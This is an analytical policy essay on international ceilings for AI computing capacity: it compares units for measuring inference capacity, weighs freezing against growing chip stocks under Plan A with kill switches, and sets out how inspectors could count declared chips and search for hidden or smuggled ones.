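The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could easily control new chips because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. He thinks finding existing ones would be only slightly harder. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Ordinary computers matter little on this view. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that someone who replaced one $40,000 H100 with hundreds of cheaper chips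 would lose much of the cheaper chips' nominal speed to communication delays and memory limits.

Counting chips also intrudes less on AI users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan's monitoring equipment would let governments read almost anything people do with AI. According to the critique, the plan would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services guaranteed not to keep customers' data. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' inference would face no more surveillance than it does today. One of the plan's authors replied to the critique that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. A treaty that only counted chips would avoid this dispute because its inspectors would have no reason to see prompts.

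But an inspector who certifies a national total has to be confident that no data centres have been missed, whereas an auditor who checks the work in one data centre learns something useful even if others exist. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were outside declared sites, those 200,000 could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days, provided one owner had them all in a single cluster. They would probably be spread among many owners, which makes such a run unlikely but also makes the chips harder to find. Ord expects undeclared chips to become even harder to find as inference grows, because inference can run on smaller sites that data centre monitoring would miss.

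Plans that regulate how chips are used also need an inventory of them, as Lifland argued about share limits. Under a ceiling on total capacity, inspectors only have to count the chips and don't have to monitor their use. Governments would then not know what the counted chips are for, so the ceiling has to be low enough for them to tolerate that.

### Low enough to matter, high enough to accept

How low is low enough depends partly on how quickly other states could react to a breakout. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs *C* FLOP, that each chip delivers *s* FLOP/s, and that other states need *T* seconds to notice the run and stop it. The ceiling *N* then has to satisfy

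*N* < *C* ÷ (*s* × *T*)

For a run the size of Grok 4's on H100s at 40% of their peak speed, *C* is 5 × 10²⁶ and *s* is 4 × 10¹⁴. The limits are:

| Time other states need | Highest ceiling that leaves them enough |
|---|---|
| 15 days | about 960,000 H100s |
| 30 days | about 480,000 |
| 90 days | about 160,000 |
| 1 year | about 40,000 |

The highest of these is just over half the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Even if other states could react in 15 days, the United States would have to give up most of its chips.

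The limits would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in training needs. At that rate, a ceiling of 480,000 would have to drop to 160,000 after one year and about 53,000 after two. Repeated cuts of this size are impractical for an agreement that might last decades, as theirs might, unless the agreement also slows research into better algorithms.

But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and states have lived with models of its ability since then. A treaty might aim to prevent something far more capable. If the dangerous run were a hundred times larger, the ceiling for a 30-day response would be 48 million H100s. That is more than twice the number of H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so every state is already below it. The formula can therefore give a ceiling that would close most American data centres or none of them, depending on *C*, which nobody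 knows.

Governments also have reasons to refuse any ceiling. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP, and that worldwide spending on data centres will approach $1 trillion. They argue that this infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have great influence over the rules for its use. A government that believes this has reason to want its rival's capacity limited, but will want a great deal in return for limiting its own.

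States would most easily accept a ceiling close to the capacity they already have. Such a ceiling would not lengthen today's breakout time, but it would keep that time from shrinking as fleets grew. A state that left the treaty would start with its permitted chips and have to build the rest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that large AI projects are taking longer to complete as they grow.

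A freeze at existing levels would suit some states much better than others. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that the United States would have about 80% of the world's compute at the start of a deal and China 8%. China might well refuse to make that gap permanent. Under Plan A, China's share would rise to 20% by 2040 and the American share would fall to 35%. This is possible without anyone destroying chips because the total would grow so much.

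### Should capacity grow during a deal?

Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world kept building data centres. On Forethought's reading, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

The main attraction of growth is that it would leave secret projects with less compute relative to everyone else. Better algorithms tend to leak because they are information, but a hidden project can't easily obtain more chips. Suppose a hidden project had 200,000 H100-equivalents and the rest of the world had 20 million, a ratio of 1%. If the monitored fleet then grew 100-fold and the hidden one did not grow, the ratio would fall to 0.01%. Under a freeze it would stay at 1%, and each algorithmic improvement that leaked would make the hidden chips more useful.

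Growth in compute might also make research safer. Developers with plenty of compute can improve AI by running very large models that reason in readable text, while those with little have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has written the most detailed criticism of the build-up, agrees that this advantage is "a big deal".

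Davidson compares the new data centres to dry tinder stacked up in a city threatened by fire. If the deal collapsed, states would race to build superintelligence with far more compute than they would have had if they had never signed it. He cites an estimate by AI Futures Project that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group's guess was about three times. The difference grows quickly when compute multiplies by 100 or 10,000. If the explosion would have taken a year with the compute of 2030, it would take roughly this long:

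| Year the deal collapses | Growth in compute | At 5 times faster per tenfold increase | At 3 times faster per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a factor of 2.8 for each tenfold increase in compute if labour stays constant, and 10 if AI agents do all the labour and their number grows with the compute. Both guesses fall within that range. The shortest times are still hard to believe. A reader commenting on Forethought's post on the forum LessWrong points out that some steps take a fixed time however much compute is available. If a researcher must wait a week for an experiment's result, a thousand times more chips will not cut the wait to ten minutes.

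Davidson also worries that more companies and countries would have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion by themselves, and that each would have reason to go first if it suspected the others of planning to. Plan A would publish new algorithms while banning the dangerous ones, so a state that left the deal could start using all the banned methods at once.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction in case the deal breaks down. The United States and China would both have kill switches for data centres built during the deal, but not for older ones. If the deal broke down, either country could destroy the new data centres, leaving the world with roughly the chips it had at the start. In case someone sabotaged the switches, the new American data centres would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Kokotajlo thinks this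 would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at data centres in the rival's own territory. He calls mutually assured compute destruction a fail-safe and says the plan could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

Engineers have at least a design for such switches. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks into each AI chip. Each block would check for a valid licence, so an attacker could not free the chip by disabling a single component. Persuading governments to accept the locations could be harder. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes one reader who could not imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres in their country, placed there as easy targets for the United States.

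Davidson thinks the threat could fail even if the switches worked. A state that planned to leave could first copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere, and perhaps send troops to defend its data centres. If Europe caught up with the two leaders, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European chips. He most doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages a state from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage a state from punishing a violator, because the punishing state would expect to lose its own data centres next.

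If the United States broke the deal, destroying all the new data centres would leave only the chips from before the deal, and China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would also lose much of its economy, because both sides would have to destroy their chip factories and robots to stop the violator from quickly rebuilding. A government would accept these losses only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion threatened everyone, and a later president might not be convinced.

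*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can show when missiles are in the air. No instrument shows dangerous AI research as clearly, so the decision could fall to experts who disagree. The critique also faults Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. One of the plan's authors replied by inviting proposals for a better structure and maintained that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

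Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Of the plans in this debate, it comes closest to a capacity ceiling. It would leave less compute for a race if the deal collapsed, but secret projects could benefit from leaked software. To limit this, he suggests better security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on the approved projects' own hardware.

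Growth is the better choice if inspectors would discover a violation within days, governments would follow through on destroying the new chips, and secret projects are the greater danger. A freeze is better if the deal is likely to collapse and governments are likely to hesitate, provided that inspectors can keep the hidden stock of chips small. The level of risk without any deal also matters. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up could add little risk. But if the risk of extinction was only 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the build-up could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

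Nobody knows yet which of these conditions will hold, and Davidson is unsure which approach is safer. He leans towards freezing hardware first because a freeze is easier to reverse. States could raise the ceiling and build more data centres if inspection and the kill switches prove reliable, although that would take time. If they build first and the safeguards then prove unreliable, someone has to persuade them to destroy their most valuable machines.

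## Units for measuring inference capacity

A ceiling on national capacity needs a unit, whether states freeze the amount or let it grow. No available unit tracks inference exactly, so a state could stay under its ceiling and still run more AI each year. How much more AI it could run depends on the unit negotiators choose.

### Chips and arithmetic speed

The simplest ceiling would limit the number of AI chips, which inspectors could count without testing them. But chips keep getting faster. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. A state with a fixed number of chips could increase its capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones. It would also have a reason to buy the biggest chips available. Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor from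 a whole silicon wafer, which would count as one chip, the same as an H100.

A ceiling in FLOP/s accounts for speed, but it has to name a number format, because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. US export rules handle this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it processes. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because it is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

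TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. This can undercount inference capacity, because some models run well with 4-bit weights. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's newer B200 does. Per unit of TPP, a B200 can do twice as many 4-bit operations as an H100 can do 8-bit ones, so a state that switched from H100s to B200s could get more output from the same total TPP.

H100-equivalents have the same weaknesses as the measure used to define them. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while MIRI's draft agreement uses TPP. The two methods give similar results for most Nvidia chips but not for the B300, because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed by half over the B200 and left its 8-bit speed unchanged. A B300 equals about 2.3 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.4 by TPP. The same fleet of B300s could count as 1 million H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed and 1.5 million by TPP.

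None of these units measures memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100, but IFP notes that it has six stacks of more advanced memory instead of five older ones. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on Llama 70B, a mid-sized language model. A state that replaced a million H100s with a million H200s could nearly double its output on such a model, while its total in chips, FLOP/s, TPP and H100-equivalents stayed the same.

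### Memory and electric power

A treaty could count memory in two ways. Memory size, in gigabytes, determines how large a model a chip can hold and how many conversations it can keep open at once. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which the chip can read that memory, which usually limits how fast a model writes. These are the figures for four Nvidia chips, mostly from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a chip research firm's catalogue:

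| Chip | TPP | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 36,000 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| B300 | 54,000 | 268 GB | 8 TB/s |

If a state had a ceiling equal to one million H100s, it could own the following number of newer chips instead:

| Unit of the ceiling | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
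| TPP | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 293,000 |
| Memory size | 567,000 | 444,000 | 299,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 698,000 | 419,000 | 419,000 |

The best chip to buy depends on which unit the treaty limits. Under a TPP ceiling, the state would do well to buy H200s, because their extra memory doesn't count toward the limit. Under a bandwidth ceiling, it could have 419,000 of either B200s or B300s, but it would prefer the B300s, which would give it 43% more TPP and 40% more memory than its original H100s.

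A limit on memory size also doesn't account for how fast the memory is or what else is in the server. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor. Operators can move stored results from long conversations to cheaper memory or disks, and SemiAnalysis now includes this in its tests. A ceiling on HBM would not count that extra storage, or any of the memory in chips from the American company Groq, which keep their data in memory built into the processor.

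Electric power can be used to measure the capacity of every kind of chip, including future designs, and some companies already report it. OpenAI disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to the peak draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. Power can be roughly converted into computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total of over 10 GW for the chips sold by then, or about 670 watts per H100-equivalent.

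Computing power per megawatt rises as chips become more efficient. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Its computing power per megawatt therefore grew by about a third each year. At that pace, a state with a fixed number of megawatts would have about four times as much computing power after five years.

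Inference per megawatt can rise much faster. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which its Vera Rubin racks did up to 30 times more agent work per megawatt than GB300 racks. This is a manufacturer's best case, but a tenth of that gain would still triple what a state could run under its power ceiling. The treaty's drafters would also have to decide whether to limit the power that chips draw or the power they could draw. If they limited only the power drawn, a state could keep a reserve of chips switched off.

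### Epoch AI's model of token output

A ceiling could instead limit output directly, in tokens per second on a reference model. This requires estimating how many tokens a given set of chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) did so for all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which filled about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. Each rack holds 72 B200s or B300s, linked by very fast connections.

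The reference model was Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI's standard short request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Every user must receive at least 35 tokens per second.

Chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

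*t* = max(*t*<sub>arithmetic</sub>, *t*<sub>data</sub>)

During prefill, when the model processes the prompt, each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. That comes to 64 billion operations per token and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for the prompt. A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so these operations take about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request.

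The rack also has to fetch the weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can fetch in about 0.87 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second. It fetches them only once for each batch of requests it processes together. For a batch of several hundred requests, prefill takes several hundred milliseconds of arithmetic and only about one millisecond of data movement.

During decode, when the model writes its answer, the rack fetches the weights again for every token. Fetching them for a 1,000-token answer takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the batch. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds to read its stored results, known as the KV cache, and Epoch AI allows another 0.5 milliseconds for arithmetic.

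Operators can overlap the two stages by doing the next batch's prefill arithmetic while the rack fetches data for the current batch. For a batch of *B* requests, the total time in milliseconds is then

*t* = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

In that time the rack writes 1,000 × *B* tokens, which gives these speeds:

| Requests in the batch | Time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
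|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to 869 simultaneous requests, adding users barely slows the rack because they share each fetch of the weights. Above that number, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so the rack's total output stops rising and each user gets slower answers.

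Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This can raise output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when data movement is the bottleneck, but it does not raise the limit set by arithmetic.

Real racks fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI measured the gap by comparing its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and fitted three corrections. Chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. At 65% of peak speed, the arithmetic for each request takes 2.3 milliseconds instead of 1.5, and the rack's limit drops from 667,000 to about 433,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI's remaining adjustments bring the estimate to about 400,000, enough for 11,400 users at the minimum speed.

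A separate benchmark gives a similar figure. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that four GB300 racks together produced 2.49 million tokens per second, or about 620,000 each. That test used faster chips and a different model, DeepSeek-R1, and did not require a minimum speed for each user.

At 400,000 tokens per second, the 27,000 GB200 racks could produce 10.8 billion. The GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts reduce it sharply:

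| Prompt and answer | Output of all GB200 and GB300 racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million |

This range equals 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. The world total was higher, because these racks held about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s.

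### Why the estimate varies fortyfold

Every row of that table has the same chips, model and answer length, and only the prompt changes. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, so the prefill arithmetic for the weights takes 16 times as long, rising from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, because the model relates each of 16 times as many tokens to 16 times as many others. Its time rises 256-fold, from about 0.3 to 77 milliseconds. These rounded figures somewhat exaggerate the slowdown that Epoch AI finds, but they show that attention causes most of it. The cache for each conversation also becomes 16 times as large, so decode has more data to read and fewer conversations fit in memory.

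Much of the gap also comes from counting only output tokens. If the treaty counted input tokens too, the racks' measured capacity would be 180 billion tokens per second with short prompts and about 65 billion with the longest ones, less than a threefold difference. A state with a ceiling on output tokens could run agents that read enormous amounts of text and write very little.

Agents already work somewhat like this. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a test based on real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, but most of the input is text that the model has already processed and can reload from its cache. In the last request of one illustrative session, the model processed only 1,600 new tokens out of about 236,500. Epoch AI's calculation treats every request as new, so it probably understates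 how much agent work the racks could do.

Measured capacity also depends on the speed promised to each user. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a Vera Rubin rack produced 48,929 tokens per second when it handled 1,536 requests at once and 804 when it handled five. Each user got about 32 tokens per second in the first case and 161 in the second. The two totals differ 61-fold, though both are correct measurements of the same type of rack. A state that reported the lower total would appear to have very little capacity.

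A ceiling in tokens per second would have to specify the reference model, the length of the prompts, the amount of cache reuse and the speed for each user. A state could still exceed its measured capacity by running a more efficient model than the reference one, or by withholding its best software from the test.

### How a ceiling in FLOP/s leaks

Hardware units are easier to check, but they increasingly understate inference capacity as chips improve. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. By these figures, each FLOP/s supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A state that kept its FLOP/s constant and renewed its chips in line with the world average would have gained nearly 80% in inference capacity without exceeding its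 FLOP/s ceiling. Three such years would multiply its capacity by more than five, although Epoch AI expects the growth in inference capacity to slow.

In May, Epoch AI still expected inference capacity to grow about as fast as arithmetic speed, which it estimated was growing 3.4-fold a year. By its proxies, demand was growing about tenfold a year. Its May model did not represent communication between chips separately. The newer estimate uses the Inference Performance Index. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* bases this index on memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), presenting the index in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve much more than one would expect from FLOP/s.

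Chips can differ much more in measured output than in arithmetic speed. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, but Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, measured up to 55 times the output when each user received 75 tokens per second. The GB300 produced up to 65 times the output of the H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. These output ratios are maximums for one large model, and a fleet with a mix of work would gain less.

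Much of the advantage comes from the connections between chips. B200 chips normally work in servers of eight, while a GB200 rack joins 72 nearly identical chips. At 60 tokens per second for each user, Patel and colleagues found that each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a server. At 130 tokens per second, the difference nearly disappeared because the work then fitted into a group of eight. A state could therefore raise its output by buying the same chips in larger racks, with little change in its FLOP/s, TPP, memory size or bandwidth.

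Better software increases output without new hardware. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's partner Nebius produced 2.7 times as many tokens with DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 racks as Nvidia's first submission had six months earlier. The engineers combined small calculations, separated prefill from decode and spread the model over more chips. The gain on Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, was 1.5-fold. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026) reported that the company's AI system Maxwell had rewritten the software for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used free program, and higher than in any comparable published result for GB300s.

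These gains probably shrink as engineers get to know a chip. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's software became up to twice as fast between December 2025 and January 2026. The older H200 showed no improvement over four months that winter, because its software was already close to the hardware's limit for that test. A ceiling would therefore be least accurate for the newest chips, which are also the ones that states most want to buy.

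### Why MIRI's draft counts memory

MIRI had a similar problem with its threshold of 16 H100s, above which an owner has to register a group of chips for monitoring. The threshold originally covered only arithmetic speed, at 253,440 TPP. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s.

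The memory limit was added because a developer could secretly train a large model on thousands of small groups of chips, each below the TPP limit, that exchange results over the internet. The draft already prohibited such training, but inspectors who found one group would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a network. The memory limit reduces the maximum size of an unregistered group from 16 H200s, with 2,256 gigabytes of memory, to nine.

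MIRI simulated such networks and estimates that the change would force an evader to use five times as many groups and spend nearly twice as much. More sites would mean more technicians who might report the project and more chances for inspectors to find it. The simulation extends published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried, so the exact factors are uncertain.

The second limit would also help restrict inference, because it counts the extra memory that makes an H200 better at running models. But it was not meant to stop inference and would not. Kimi K2.6 needs 500 gigabytes for its weights and would fit in an unregistered group of chips, with memory left for many conversations.

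### A composite index

A national ceiling could extend MIRI's method by giving each chip a single score. The score could be the highest of three ratios, comparing the chip's TPP, memory size and memory bandwidth with the H100's. An H200 would then count as 1.8 H100s, a B200 as 2.4 and a B300 as 3.4. A state could replace a million H100s with 567,000 H200s. If each H200 produced 1.9 times as much as an H100, the state would gain about 8%, instead of the 90% it would gain by replacing them one for one.

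This seems to contradict Epoch AI's model, in which the slower of arithmetic and data movement determines the speed. A chip with plenty of memory and a slow processor would score high but do little work. But large services already run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, as Patel and colleagues describe. A state could buy some chips with fast arithmetic for prefill and others with fast memory for decode. If the treaty scored each chip by its weakest feature, it would undercount both kinds.

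US export policy offers a precedent for using more than one number. One of its tests for chips sets thresholds for both TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second). The H200 is below both thresholds, and the B200 is above both. This test sorts chips into categories, but a treaty ceiling requires adding up their scores, so errors in the scores carry over into the national totals.

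The index would need to include the connections between chips as a separate factor, because the same chip can provide almost three times as much inference capacity in a large rack as in a small server. The treaty body could score whole racks, or score each chip according to the largest group its fast connections allow. The second method would be harder to evade, because under the first a state could declare separate servers and join them later. However, the second method would overstate the capacity of chips being used in smaller groups than their connections allow.

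To choose the weights for these features, the treaty body would have to test chips on an agreed set of tasks, including short chats and long agent sessions, with a minimum speed for each. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, already runs suitable tests. It replays real programming sessions and measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting set response speeds. Inspectors should run the tests themselves, using the best software available, because a state benefits from reporting slow results. The threefold difference between doubleAI's software and vLLM shows how much even an honest tester with ordinary tools could underestimate a chip's performance.

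Even careful testers could disagree about the totals. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built price indices for AI services, which also combine many products of different quality. Prices fell by about 10% a year under the method that statistical agencies use for software, and by about 52% a year after adjustment for the models' quality. Zhu then excluded benchmarks that might have been contaminated, for instance because models had seen the questions in training. This hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the index's annual rate by 0.49 log points, more than half of the quality-adjusted fall. An index of chips could likewise rank them correctly and still put a state's total far too high or too low.

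### Revising the index

New chips and better software would make any set of scores outdated. Legal scholars call this governance misspecification. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains how a rule can become ineffective, or even harmful, when its proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. A fairly simple remedy for new chips is to bar states from installing a new model, or counting it towards their ceilings, until the treaty body has tested it. Chipmakers would have to supply samples before sales began.

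Old chips are harder to score because new software can make them more productive. Suppose a state is exactly at its ceiling and new software makes its chips 2.7 times as productive. If the treaty body raised their scores to match, the state would have to switch off 63% of them, even though it had bought no new ones. Few governments would sign a treaty that could require this. If the scores stayed the same, the state could run 2.7 times as much inference and still comply with the treaty.

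A compromise could use the finding that software gains shrink with time. Each new chip would get a provisional score well above its first test result, to allow for the improvements that engineers usually make in the first year. The treaty body would retest the chip after a year or so and then fix the score. States would know the highest possible score when they bought the chip, and later corrections could only free up room under the ceiling. If the allowance were too small, some capacity would still go uncounted. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a rolling process in which Artificial Analysis already repeats its tests as software and models change. The treaty body would need this kind of record to set the allowance.

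A chip score cannot account for better models, which let a state do more with the same number of tokens. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his computation limits if better algorithms made that necessary. The agency would need to measure how much models had improved. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. But prices also fall when chips or software improve, and the chip score would already cover part of that. If the agency used the whole fall in price to lower the limits, it would count some improvements twice.

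The treaty also has to specify who can change the scores. If every member had to agree, a state whose chips were scored too low could block the correction. The treaty could make new scores take effect on a fixed date each year unless a large majority rejected them, and limit how far one revision could move any state's total. A limit of 10% a year, for example, would give governments time to adjust, but the totals would take more than ten years to reflect a 2.7-fold gain in software.

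## Verifying a national total

Once a treaty has a score for each type of chip, inspectors can work out a state's capacity by counting its chips and adding up the scores. They can count the chips at declared data centres by visiting them, but they also have to estimate how many chips the state has left out of its declaration.

Inspectors who enforce a ceiling don't need to know what the chips are doing, but they do need to count sites too small for a banned training run, which inspectors enforcing a training threshold can ignore. A site with 200 H100s would need about 200 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but a thousand such sites have as much capacity as one data centre with 200,000 H100s.

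*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four goals. Inspectors would confirm that a state produced its declared models and outputs as it claims, that these have the properties the rules require, that known data centres have done no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of hidden chips. To verify a ceiling on total capacity, inspectors need only search for hidden chips and count the known ones.

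### Tracking new chips and watching declared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of AI treaties into three tasks: getting every new chip into a monitored facility, making sure those facilities follow the rules, and finding existing chips outside them. The eight proposals it compares concentrate on the second task, although a national ceiling depends more on the other two.

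New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years.

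American export controls show what can happen without such a system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 reached China, but treaty inspectors would look for this kind of gap between deliveries and chips on site.

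Counting the chips at declared sites needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Most visits would involve a handful of owners, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as calculated by Epoch AI.

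A chip could also report its own location. It would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. A government might prefer this to visits, since it reveals only a rough location. But the chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect the method to require better chip security than exists now.

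### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much an outsider can find. From public sources, Epoch AI had identified facilities that housed 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. (The total is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips.) That search covered only large sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage had risen to an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. The 15% figure was therefore low partly because the search was still at an earlier stage.

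Owners are easier to identify than sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small but known and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The true limit may be higher, because a company can own chips that are not at their recorded locations.

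The figure for China probably leaves out smuggled chips. If 660,000 is a third of the country's capacity, the total is closer to two million than to 1.12 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats its title question as open and tries to answer it in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working out how many it would need to train and run its known models. Treaty inspectors could likewise compare the number of chips a state declares with the number its AI services would need, and ask the state to explain any large shortfall.

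Satellites can find large data centres because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may do better, but states may also try to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

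More efficient chips will make the search harder. If computing power per megawatt keeps growing by about a third a year, as OpenAI's has, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s after five years but be no easier to detect by satellite.

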